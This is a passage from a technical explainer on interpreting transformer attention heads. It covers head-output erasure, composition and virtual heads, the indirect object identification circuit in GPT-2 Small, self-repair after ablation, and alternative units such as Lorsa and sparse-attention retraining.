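This ratio is 1 if all of b remains in the stream and 0 if the stream has no component along b left. For head 2 in layer 0, it was about 1 after the head wrote its output, stayed there through layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to b, and together they removed about 91 per cent of b in the median case.

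To test whether the six heads were responding to head 2, the researchers subtracted head 2's output from the vectors those heads used to compute their values, but left the queries and keys unchanged. The ratio after layer 2's heads rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on those heads reading head 2's output. The ratio fell somewhat in later layers, which suggests that other components also help to erase that output.

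The erasure distorted attribution. Janiak and colleagues attributed the logit difference between the model's two leading predictions at each position in 30 passages. The credit for head 2 had a correlation of −0.70 with the credit for the erasing part of the layer 2 heads. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61 per cent of head 2's apparent contribution.

They also looked for prompts on which attribution would make head 2 seem useful. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Attribution credits head 2 with favouring "bottom" over "top". But on this prompt and three others, the head's credit hardly changed when they replaced its input with unrelated text. The same replacement greatly changed the credit of the heads with the highest attributions on these prompts.

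Janiak and colleagues conclude that head 2 does not directly contribute to these predictions. The replacement test alone shows only that the head's push towards "bottom" does not depend on the prompt. A head could push towards "bottom" in every text and still affect the output. The erasure measurements provide the evidence that later heads cancel most of this push. The study covers one head in a small model and does not identify what uses the head's output before the erasure. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, since constant pushes then tend to average out, and checking attributions with activation patching.

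Oskin's results suggest that cancellation is common, though not all of it is necessarily erasure. Oskin counted each MLP neuron and each dimension of a head's result vector as a separate component. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. In a model of GPT-2 Small's size, 53 components accounted for 90 per cent of the net contribution to a typical prediction, but it took 23,971 to account for 90 per cent of the total when the magnitudes of positive and negative contributions were added together.

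When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 components with the most credit, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42 to 50 per cent of the amount their attributions implied. The remaining components had changed what they computed. Ranking components by credit was still useful, because removing the top 128 changed almost every prediction, whereas removing 128 random components changed at most 5 per cent.

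### Heads that work through other heads

The erasing heads in GELU-4L are an example of composition, in which a later head reads what an earlier one wrote. There are three types, depending on which of the later head's matrices does the reading:

- In Q-composition, the earlier head's output changes the later head's query and so affects what it looks for.
- In K-composition, it changes a key and so affects which positions match. Induction works this way.
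- In V-composition, it changes a value and so affects what the later head copies.

Q- and K-composition affect where the later head attends. With V-composition, the two heads together act like a further head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. If head 1 moves information from position k to position j, and head 2 moves it on from j to i, the combined attention pattern and OV circuit are

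A^(2∘1) = A² A¹ and W_OV^(2∘1) = W_OV² W_OV¹

where the numbers 1 and 2 label the heads. Suppose both heads give 0.9 of their attention to the previous token. The virtual head then gives 0.81 of its attention to the token two places back, where neither head needs to attend. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attended to the previous token but none that attended two tokens back, and suggested that virtual heads may already do that work. A virtual head could also carry out a more abstract instruction, such as attending to the subject of the previous clause.

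A model has far more virtual heads than ordinary ones. Take a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total. Its layers form 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, and each pair of layers offers 12 × 12 = 144 pairs of heads, which makes 9,504 two-head paths. Another 380,160 paths run through three heads. Most of these paths may carry almost nothing, because each later head has to attend to the right position and read the directions the earlier head writes to.

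When a path runs through several heads, direct attribution gives all the credit to the last one, because only that head writes the vector that reaches the logits. One can split the last head's output according to which earlier component supplied each part of the values it copied. But an earlier head has a different effect through each later head that reads its output, so a full account of what it does would have to cover all of them.

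It is uncertain how much virtual heads matter in practice. Elhage and colleagues measured their joint effect in a two-layer model without MLPs. They recorded the attention patterns and reran the model with those patterns fixed, which preserved K- and Q-composition. When they also prevented the second layer's heads from copying anything the first layer's heads had written, the loss hardly changed. They expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, which have many more of them. Still, any kind of composition can be essential even in a small model. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) ablates the separate query, key and value connections between heads to find which ones a two-layer model needs for its task.

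### A head that finds Zambia at the word "a"

Composition can also make an attention pattern look meaningless. The clearest example is the place-linking head in Claude Haiku 3.5. Luger and colleagues call its behaviour same-set suppression because it tends not to attend from a place to things that belong with it.

The researchers first saw that the tokens with the most attention were mostly places, along with some people and teams. In one passage, the head attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team for which Kidd is best known. This suggested that the head did not simply link things that belong together. The researchers then wrote their own sentences. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi and not to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe. These results led to the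 test with misplaced cities described earlier.

The head's weights show how it picks out the misplaced city. Luger and colleagues computed its query for each country and its key for each city, then subtracted the average query and the average key. They compared the results using cosine similarity:

| Vectors compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| A country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
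| The country's query and the keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
| The country's query and the keys of cities elsewhere | +0.01 |

A country and its cities start out slightly similar, and the head's query and key matrices reverse this relationship. The value near zero for other cities suggests that the head does not raise a city's score for being foreign. It only has to lower the scores of the country's own cities, which can leave most of the attention for foreign ones. Suppose every city gets a score of 4 for being a city, but the country's own cities then lose 4. If there are four of the country's own cities, one foreign city and ten other tokens that score 0, the foreign city receives e⁴/(e⁴ + 14), or about 80 per cent of the attention.

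In the passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" to the word "a" because another head had written Zambian features there. To find that other head, Luger and colleagues first broke the attention score down into features. The largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key.

The only earlier word connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. The researchers therefore looked for heads that attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", and found one whose OV circuit wrote the Zambian features that the place-linking head read at "a". In this case of K-composition, the place-linking head was responding to features in the residual stream at "a" that described "chikumbuso".

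The country swaps described earlier support this account. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, cut the attention to "a" almost as much as replacing it with "Zambia" did. Swapping in other African countries reduced the attention less, but the median was 0.27, still far below the original 0.87, so a mismatch between countries does not explain all of the attention from "Ivory". The head also attended from the place that did not fit, whereas in the test sentences it attended to the place that did not fit. Luger and colleagues think both are cases of a broader behaviour.

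These replacements tested the query. Researchers could test the key in the same way by removing the earlier head's output at "a" and checking whether the attention falls. Luger and colleagues do not report doing this, but the attention would probably fall, because what the earlier head writes matches what the place-linking head reads. If they are right, ablating the earlier head would change where the place-linking head attends, and an experimenter who saw only the final prediction might wrongly conclude that the earlier head compares countries.

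### Which job did the ablation remove?

Ablation captures the indirect effects that attribution misses, but it removes all of a head's functions at once. As Kadem and Zheng point out, ablating a polysemantic head can show that the head is important without showing which of its functions makes it important.

Ablating the invented head that matches brackets and finds the subjects of verbs might raise the model's average loss by 0.02 per token. That increase could come from losing the bracket job, if this adds 2 to the loss at 1 per cent of positions, or from losing the verb job, if this adds 0.5 at 4 per cent of positions. If one job helps the model and the other harms it by the same amount, the average loss will not change, and the head will seem to do nothing.

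Using prompts written for a single job solves only part of this problem. A sentence that tests brackets will probably also contain a verb. If researchers ablate the head at every position, they also remove what it wrote at the verb, and later heads may have needed that to predict the bracket. The experiments on the four-layer model's head that does induction and follows indentation dealt with this by intervening only at the position where each behaviour occurred. A more precise method is to remove only one of the head's rules. In the invented head, subtracting 8 q₁k₁ᵀ from W_QK would disable bracket matching and leave the verb rule intact. In a real head, researchers would first have to find the directions for each job.

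*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows that even a repeatable effect may not be specific to the task. GPT-2 Small had to complete four-word lists it had already seen once, a form of induction. Huang chose the five heads whose ablation did the most harm on half of the examples, then tested them on the other half. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads.

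Huang then checked whether the five heads mattered more for copying than for simple addition. They did, but about 8 per cent of random sets of five heads showed at least as large a difference, and 27 per cent did when Huang repeated the experiment with more examples. Four of the five heads were in the first two layers, and none of the five was one of the layer 5 induction heads described earlier. Early heads may supply information that many later computations use, so ablating them could harm copying even if they have no special role in it. The induction heads might have failed to stand out because other heads can do the same work.

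Huang also found a mistake in existing code meant to ablate single heads. The code set 64 coordinates of the attention layer's output to zero, but each head has its own block of 64 coordinates only before the multiplication by W_O. Afterwards, every head can write to all 768 coordinates, so the code deleted a small part of every head's output. The code's estimates of the heads' importance had a correlation of only 0.06 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

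## What did the best-studied circuit show about labelling heads by job?

GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this ability to 26 attention heads and labelled each one with a job. Other researchers have since studied the circuit many times, so its history is a good test of such labels. The labels helped researchers predict the results of new interventions, but some reflected the particular test sentences more than the heads' general behaviour.

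### Tracing the circuit

Researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). Each sentence names two people, repeats one of the names, and stops where the other name should follow. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, with the two names in either order. They scored the model by subtracting the repeated name's logit from the correct name's. This difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 sentences.

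To find the heads responsible, they developed path patching. Unlike ordinary activation patching, which lets all later components respond, it tests one connection at a time, such as the one from an early head to a later head's queries:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, and save every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again, but take the early head's output from the copy. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, and record the queries that the later head would now form.
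3. Run the original sentence a last time, replace only those queries, and see how far the logit difference falls.

Wang and colleagues first looked for the heads that directly affect the logits, then worked backwards, looking each time for the heads that fed the ones they had already found. They let the MLPs' outputs change during each test, so they counted an effect that passes through an MLP as direct.

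The circuit works out which name occurs twice and outputs the other one. In the example, where "John" occurs twice, the seven classes of head do the following:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and mark the name as repeated |
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
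| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first, and also mark the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Raise the logit of "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

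Wang and colleagues tested several of the labels separately. When they passed names through a name mover's OV circuit, the same name was among the five most promoted tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") write two signals that the name movers read: the name to avoid and where that name first appeared. The researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both signals pointed to the wrong person. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77 when only the name signal was wrong, and to −0.99 when only the position signal was wrong. With both wrong it was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". This is good evidence that the heads steer the choice, although Wang and colleagues could not say exactly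 what the position signal recorded.

### Is the list of heads right?

They then checked the whole circuit against three criteria. The first, faithfulness, is whether the circuit performs as well as the full model. To test this, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, and left the MLPs alone. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. However, a simpler circuit with 13 heads, and no negative or backup name movers, came even closer to the full model, so faithfulness alone can't show which list of heads is right.

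A faithfulness test can also miss half of a mechanism. If a model has two separate circuits that can each do the whole job, either one will look faithful by itself. The second criterion, completeness, therefore requires the circuit and the full model to still agree after the same heads are removed from both. Wang and colleagues found that the two did agree when random sets of heads or whole classes were removed. But when they searched for the sets that caused the most disagreement, they found a gap of 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. These sets usually mixed several classes, and one contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The model can evidently do much of the task in ways that the circuit leaves out.

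The third criterion, minimality, requires every head to be needed. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head matter. Removing each head then changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of the original value, though two of the backup heads only just passed.

### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads unexpectedly when they removed all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads had started to do the same job. Among the heads not already in another class, the researchers chose the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers.

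Before the removal, four of these eight heads behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two favoured the repeated name. The label therefore groups them by how they respond to an experiment, and we can infer little from it about what they normally do. Rushing and Nanda report that backup heads also move names in ordinary text, when no heads have been removed. One of the eight, head 2 in layer 10, is the head that Kissane and colleagues found copying digits and completing web addresses.

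Backup heads are also hard to find by removing one head at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked 141 heads, leaving out the three name movers, by the effect of removing each one. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head only about 60 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. Ranking the heads instead by how much each one's importance grew after the name movers were removed raised the figure to 94 per cent.

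McDougall and colleagues worked out part of how the circuit compensates when name movers are removed. When a name mover copies a name, backup heads attend less to that name, and negative name movers attend to it more. Removing the name movers reverses both effects, so the backup heads copy the name and the negative heads suppress it less. The two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation. But the backup heads barely reacted when the researchers removed only the part of the name movers' output that directly predicts the name, so they must be responding to something else in that output, which is still unidentified.

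### How much do models compensate?

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda measure it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up for more than half of the loss.

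McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it recalled facts. When they removed a whole attention layer from the middle of the model, later components restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. A later attention layer contributed more, and MLPs that had been lowering the logit now lowered it less. Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup heads form because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, though it could still have contributed in GPT-2.

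Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for single heads on ordinary text in the later layers of several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. They estimate, very roughly, that the change in the final normalisation alone makes up for 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution, without any other head taking over.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures these causes separately in GPT-2 XL. When ten heads that favoured the right answer were removed, self-repair came to 0.97 logits. Larger contributions from other heads and MLPs made up 0.51 of this, and the rest came from weaker copy suppression and from normalisation. Training can also change the amount of self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that it grew for one of the name movers when GPT-2 was fine-tuned on IOI sentences.

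"Repair" may be a misleading word for some of this. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that heads already oppose each other in the intact model, and that removing one exposes this opposition. This describes the negative name movers well, since they oppose the name movers in every normal run. It fits the backup heads less well, because most of their effect appears only after the removal. In many newer models, each layer also tends to partly reverse the one before it. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found this in five of seven model families in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this can't explain the IOI results.

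Self-repair makes a head look less important than it is, but rarely hides an important head completely. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out after partial repair. Heads of moderate importance are more likely to be wrongly included or left out.

### What the position signal recorded

Wang and colleagues used sentences with longer openings, which moved both mentions of the repeated name but kept the distance between them the same. The logit difference hardly changed, so they expected the position signal to record that distance.

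Kissane and colleagues found a different answer with their SAEs. When they removed the features in the output of attention layer 5 one at a time, three clearly mattered for the task. All three were active on repeated tokens that had previously appeared next to "and". This suggested that the signal records whether the repeated name came before or after "and" in the opening phrase, "Mary and John".

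They tested this without the SAEs, by replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second mention of the repeated name. In one test, the replacements came from sentences with different names and extra text both at the start and between the two mentions. Only the order around "and" stayed the same, yet the model kept 93 per cent of its logit difference, measured against setting those outputs to zero. In the other test, the only difference was that the replacement sentences had "alongside" instead of "and", and the model kept 43 per cent. If the signal had recorded the distance between the mentions, the first test should have done more damage. If it had recorded only which name came second, changing "and" to "alongside" should have had almost no effect.

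This revision left the list of heads unchanged but corrected the account of what some of them write. It may also explain why the circuit uses induction heads, which seem to have the wrong job. They attend to the token just after the first "John", which is "and" if John was named first and "went" if he was named second. Ordinary induction therefore already picks up the information that the name movers need. Wang and colleagues had noticed that the induction heads were doing something other than predicting the next token, but did not investigate how they did it.

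The head-by-head analysis had found where the signal came from, but identifying its meaning required features. The evidence is from the combined output of two attention layers, so it does not show how much of the signal each induction head writes.

### Does the circuit hold for other prompts?

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to design sentences that should confuse the model. If the model picks the right name by detecting which one is repeated, repeating both should cause mistakes. In a prompt about John giving something to Mary, they inserted "Mary had a good day" just before the sentence about the gift. The model preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was only 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the increase.

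The prediction got the direction of the effect right, but the model did better than the simple account of the circuit suggests. If the model discarded every repeated name, it would have none left to output. It still preferred the correct name about 77 per cent of the time, so it must use other information too. The researchers also admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

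The choice of score also limits the result. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 Small gets 79.7 per cent of IOI prompts right, compared with the 99.3 per cent Wang and colleagues originally reported. Much of the gap could come from scoring, because Wang and colleagues checked only whether the model ranked the correct name above the other name, and it might rank a third word above both. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) also compares only the two names, and counts 640 errors in 60,000 prompts, or about 1 per cent. The circuit explains how the model chooses between two names but not why it expects a name at all, because Wang and colleagues replaced the other heads' outputs with averages from sentences where a name also belonged at the end.

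Rewording a prompt does not always change the circuit much. When *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) retraced circuits in two larger models that were rating text, rewording the instructions changed the circuits about as much as drawing a different sample of the same data. That is encouraging, but the tasks were different, and rewording instructions is a smaller change than adding a second repeated name.

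### The same heads in another task

If each circuit applied to only one task, labelling its heads would reveal little about the model as a whole. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the IOI heads in a seemingly unrelated task. The prompt lists three objects with their colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. They used GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 Small did poorly on the colour task.

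They first found a similar IOI circuit in the larger model, but its negative name mover helps the model answer correctly. This head attends only to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit, whereas the heads with the same label in GPT-2 Small work against the correct answer.

The two tasks share 25 of their 32 most important heads, or 78 per cent. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated token and the same late heads copy the answer. The circuits differ mainly in the middle, where inhibition heads steer the late heads away from the wrong name in IOI, while three other heads point them towards the right colour in the colour task. Tasks don't always overlap this much. GPT-2 Small's circuit for a greater-than task has almost nothing in common with its IOI circuit.

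GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6 per cent of the time. The inhibition heads were active but didn't help, because they attended to all the colours. Merullo and colleagues predicted that these heads would help if they attended only to the wrong colours, as they attend to the wrong name in IOI. When the researchers forced three inhibition heads and the negative name mover to do this, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent with no new mistakes.

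The researchers had to supply the information about which colours were wrong, so the higher accuracy does not mean that the model could have solved the task by itself. Part of the gain is also unsurprising, because the negative name mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The better evidence is that changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5 per cent. Most of this effect came through the late heads, which attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the logits. Labels from a task about names had correctly predicted how one group of heads would affect another in a task about colours.

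Differences between heads can also guide model design. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) redesigned a small Qwen model so that only the heads most important for retrieving information from long texts kept full attention. The rest used linear attention, which takes less computation. With seven linear heads for every full one, the model handled long texts about as well as a design with three linear layers for every full-attention layer. This supports treating heads as separate units, but the method requires knowing only which heads matter for retrieval, and those heads could have other jobs as well.

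A head reused across tasks can look polysemantic if its original label was too narrow, as "name mover" probably was. Most of the name movers and backup heads in GPT-2 Small also raise the logit of the correct next token in repeated sequences of random tokens. A broader label, such as "copies a token from earlier in the text", would cover names, colours, random tokens and the digits that head 2 in layer 10 copies. It probably wouldn't cover the random-looking characters that the same head predicts at the end of web addresses.

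## Is there a better unit than the head?

Researchers have tried several replacements for the head, and each makes part of an attention layer easier to explain. Some methods imitate the layer with thousands of smaller heads, others split a single head's attention score into parts, and one retrains the model so that its heads attend to far fewer tokens. No method yet gives units that explain both where a layer attends and what it writes. Heads remain good enough for some purposes.

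### What a better unit would have to handle

Work on MLPs is further along than work on attention. Researchers can imitate an MLP with a transcoder, a wider network of the same design in which only a few neurons are active at a time. Each neuron reads along one direction and writes along one direction, so its behavior is fairly easy to describe. Luger and colleagues want an equivalent for attention, a set of "attentional features" that each do one job and together reproduce the layer's output. They expect such a feature to look roughly like a head, perhaps with a different dimension or a modified nonlinear function.

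They see four obstacles:

- Nobody knows in general what attentional features look like, so researchers study heads as a stand-in.
- A head can do several jobs.
- Several heads may share one job.
- A feature may need many dimensions, which would make it hard to describe even if researchers had found exactly the right unit.

They suspect that a good decomposition would separate the line-width head's three jobs but keep the answer-selection head as a single feature with many dimensions. They also doubt that a sum of one-dimensional heads can closely approximate every real head. Most features might need only two to six dimensions, a range in which researchers have interpreted features before, but some might need nearly as many as the head has.

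### Thousands of heads with one output direction each

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced each attention layer with thousands of small heads, a design they call Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. A Lorsa head chooses where to attend in the usual way, but everything it copies passes through a single number. If w_v is the direction it reads and w_o the direction it writes, its activation at position i is

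z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_v · x_j)

and it adds z_i w_o to the stream. At each position, Lorsa keeps only the heads with the largest activations. The researchers trained it to reproduce the original layer's output, using about 800 million tokens of text for each model. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replaced the 12 heads in each layer, with 64 active at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replaced 32, with 128 active.

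Many of the small heads have narrow roles. One Lorsa head in Pythia performs induction only for the word "you". It attends to an earlier "you" if the word before that "you", such as "thank" or "with", matches the current word. In Llama, some Lorsa heads each pick out one property of a number in a sum. For "36 + 62 =", one head is active when the first number is between 27 and 43, another when it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and a third when it ends in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only first number that activates all three.

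To measure how readable the small heads are, the researchers had GPT-4o describe each one from examples and then use the description to predict its behaviour on other text. They compared the scores with those of SAE features in 24 tests on Pythia. Lorsa heads scored better in six and worse in three, with no clear difference in the other 15. Lorsa heads are therefore about as readable as SAE features, with the advantage that each has an attention pattern.

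He and colleagues also traced the Lorsa heads in Pythia back to the original heads. About half came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and the remaining eighth from more than three. They treat this spread as evidence of attention superposition, but it may show only that several heads contribute to the same task, as may the transcoder results described earlier. The "you" head, for example, draws about equally on two original heads that both perform induction.

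Lorsa explains less about where heads attend. Its heads share query and key weights in groups, so the 6,000 Lorsa heads for a Pythia layer have only 96 different attention patterns. Those patterns also need as many dimensions as the original ones; performance fell sharply with fewer. When Lorsa reused the original heads' query and key weights, it failed to explain 12.4 per cent of the variation in the layer's output. Learning its own weights from scratch only reduced that to 11.3 per cent. Most Lorsa heads were never active, and early attempts failed to find Lorsa heads that work together through queries and keys, as a previous-token head and an induction head do.

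### Why copying splits into many pieces

A Lorsa head has one output direction, so it can change how strongly it writes but not what it writes. Copying "Sally" and copying "Tom" require different output directions, so a single Lorsa head can copy only one of these names. He and colleagues list separate Lorsa heads in Pythia that perform induction for "ve", for last names and for abbreviations, as well as three in one layer that share the label "abbreviations in parentheses".

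Succession splits in the same way, even when the original computation is simple. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle. A head can then turn any day into the next by rotating the circle by about 51 degrees, which takes only two dimensions. Two units with one output direction each could together produce the same rotation. To turn Monday at (1, 0) into Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), the first would write 0.62 along one axis and the second would write 0.78 along the other. But both units would be active for almost every day, and neither would correspond to anything a person would recognise. On some days their activations would also have to be negative, which Lorsa does not allow.

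With one unit for each day of the week, only one of the seven needs to be active at a time. The Monday unit reads along the Monday direction and writes "Tuesday". A method that limits the number of active units will tend to learn these seven, and each is easy to label. However, none of them contains the rule they share, which is to move one step around the circle. Studying six of the units would not let someone predict the seventh.

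Multi-token transcoders and SAEs trained on attention outputs have the same limitation. But Luger and colleagues point out that units with one-direction outputs can in principle separate a polysemantic head's jobs, and that a single unit can represent a job shared by several heads because the heads' outputs add up to one vector.

Another option is to keep the head and describe its output with several directions. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) expresses each head's output in Mistral-7B as a combination of a few directions that stand for tokens. The examples come from trivia questions, so they may not show what the same heads output on other text.

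### Taking the attention score apart

These output features don't explain why a head attends to one token and not another. Kamath and colleagues developed QK attribution to explain this for a model's own heads. They use an SAE to find features, then write the attention score as the sum over feature pairs described earlier, plus terms for a constant and for the part of the stream that the SAE fails to capture. If 100 features are active at each position, 10,000 of the terms are for feature pairs. The researchers rank all the terms by size and read the largest.

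They also need to know which heads matter for the prediction. For a feature s at position j and a feature t at position i, one layer later, they measure how much of the connection passes through a given head:

a_s(j) a_t(i) A_ij (f_tᵀ W_OV f_s)

Here a_s(j) and a_t(i) are the strengths of the two features. The researchers follow features through one layer at a time because the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features.

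In one example, Haiku reads a passage about visiting Aunt Sally that ends with a second "Aunt", and completes it with "Sally". The first step of induction requires heads to attend from "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it. In an attention plot, these heads would seem to simply attend to the previous token. According to the attributions, they attended mainly because a feature for first names matched a feature for titles that come before names, although the researchers had not yet measured how much position contributes.

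Kamath and colleagues then tested the second step, in which heads attend from the new "Aunt" to "Sally". They removed "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads, and the model offered other names for aunts. They needed to change so many heads because other heads compensated. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, changing fewer than half as many heads had the same effect. A feature that many heads read can therefore be easier to test than any single head.

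QK attributions explain individual attention scores, but not how those scores compete. The method gives the scores for every token, but someone still has to search them for the comparison that matters. In the multiple-choice example, SAE errors also obscured what came from other tokens, so the researchers could not fully trace how the model had identified the correct option. Each attribution concerns one pair of tokens in one text, so it does not predict what the head will do elsewhere.

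Singular vectors offer a much shorter list of candidates. A head of dimension 64 has at most 64 pairs, and researchers can compute them from the weights without training an SAE. But a singular vector need not correspond to a feature. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) investigated when it does. They trained a small network to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, and a head to attend when the query contained one particular feature and the key contained another. After training, W_QK had one large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along those two features.

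The researchers proved that in this case the singular vectors match the feature directions exactly if the features are spread evenly in all directions. If they are not, the singular vectors are still the feature directions, adjusted for how the features overlap. In a larger network, a head learned 20 pairs of features, and all of them lined up with its singular vectors. This was partly because training moved the features the head used until they were at right angles to the others. But the researchers had also given the 20 pairs different target scores, which avoids the tie that let singular vectors mix brackets with verbs in the invented head. When a head had to handle more features than it had dimensions, some features overlapped, though most singular vectors still matched a single feature.

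Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If each singular vector pair detects one pair of features, only a few of the 64 terms should account for a head's attention to a token. They measured this in the IOI heads of GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, using the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. In Pythia, one to four terms were typically enough to reach the total. When the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors, attention was no longer concentrated in a few terms, so a few large singular values cannot explain the result.

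The count of one to four may still be too low, because it is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total, and terms can be negative. For example, if the terms are 5, 4, −3 and −2, the total is 4 and the first term reaches it alone, even though the other three also affect the score. The test also covers only one task and does not show what any singular vector means.

More recently, *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) used weights and activations together. Like Bushnaq and colleagues, Cao and colleagues split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. In their method, each piece is active only when a matching feature is present in the residual stream, which ties the pieces to what the model represents on real text. They divided all 72 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small into 442,368 pieces and looked for the IOI circuit. In one induction head,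 they found a query piece active on names and a key piece active on tokens following names. Removing this pair weakened the head's induction pattern, and removing a different pair weakened the attention of an S-inhibition head.

The pieces can be too coarse. To find the right earlier token, the induction head has to distinguish the token after "John" from the token after any other name, and the piece the method found does not make this distinction. But the method works on larger models than earlier parameter decompositions did. Cao and colleagues gave a language model four texts that activated one piece and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. It was right 57 per cent of the time for pieces of a single matrix from Qwen-3-8B, compared with 22 per cent for the method of Bushnaq and colleagues and 20 per cent by chance.

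### Retraining a model to use less attention

Another approach is to change the model so there is less to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrained GPT-2 Small and OLMo-7B with a gate on every connection between two tokens in every head. Each gate is either open or closed, and the query and key determine how likely it is to open. Training reduced the expected number of open gates while holding the model's loss at a chosen target. When all the gates at a position are closed, the head writes nothing there, so it no longer has to attend to a harmless token.

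After this training, GPT-2 used 0.22 per cent of its attention connections and OLMo used 0.44 per cent. Most positions in GPT-2's heads read from no token. Average loss rose only slightly. The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, up from 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo, up from 2.25, which correspond to perplexity increases of about 2 and 4 per cent. Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. OLMo also kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks, although an average loss could hide damage to rare abilities.

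The circuits in the retrained models are smaller. When GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, 61 heads were needed to account for 90 per cent of its preference for the right letter before retraining, and nine afterwards. Across several tasks, the circuits in the retrained models had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the retrained model carried 80 per cent of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model.

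This makes attention much easier to trace, but it does not make heads monosemantic. Draye and colleagues counted heads and connections, and a head with few connections could still do unrelated jobs. The retrained model may also work differently from the original, because its computation could be reorganised during training. Someone free to choose a model might accept a slightly worse one that is easier to inspect, but using the retrained model to understand an existing one would require showing that the simpler circuit was already part of it.

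### The case for keeping heads

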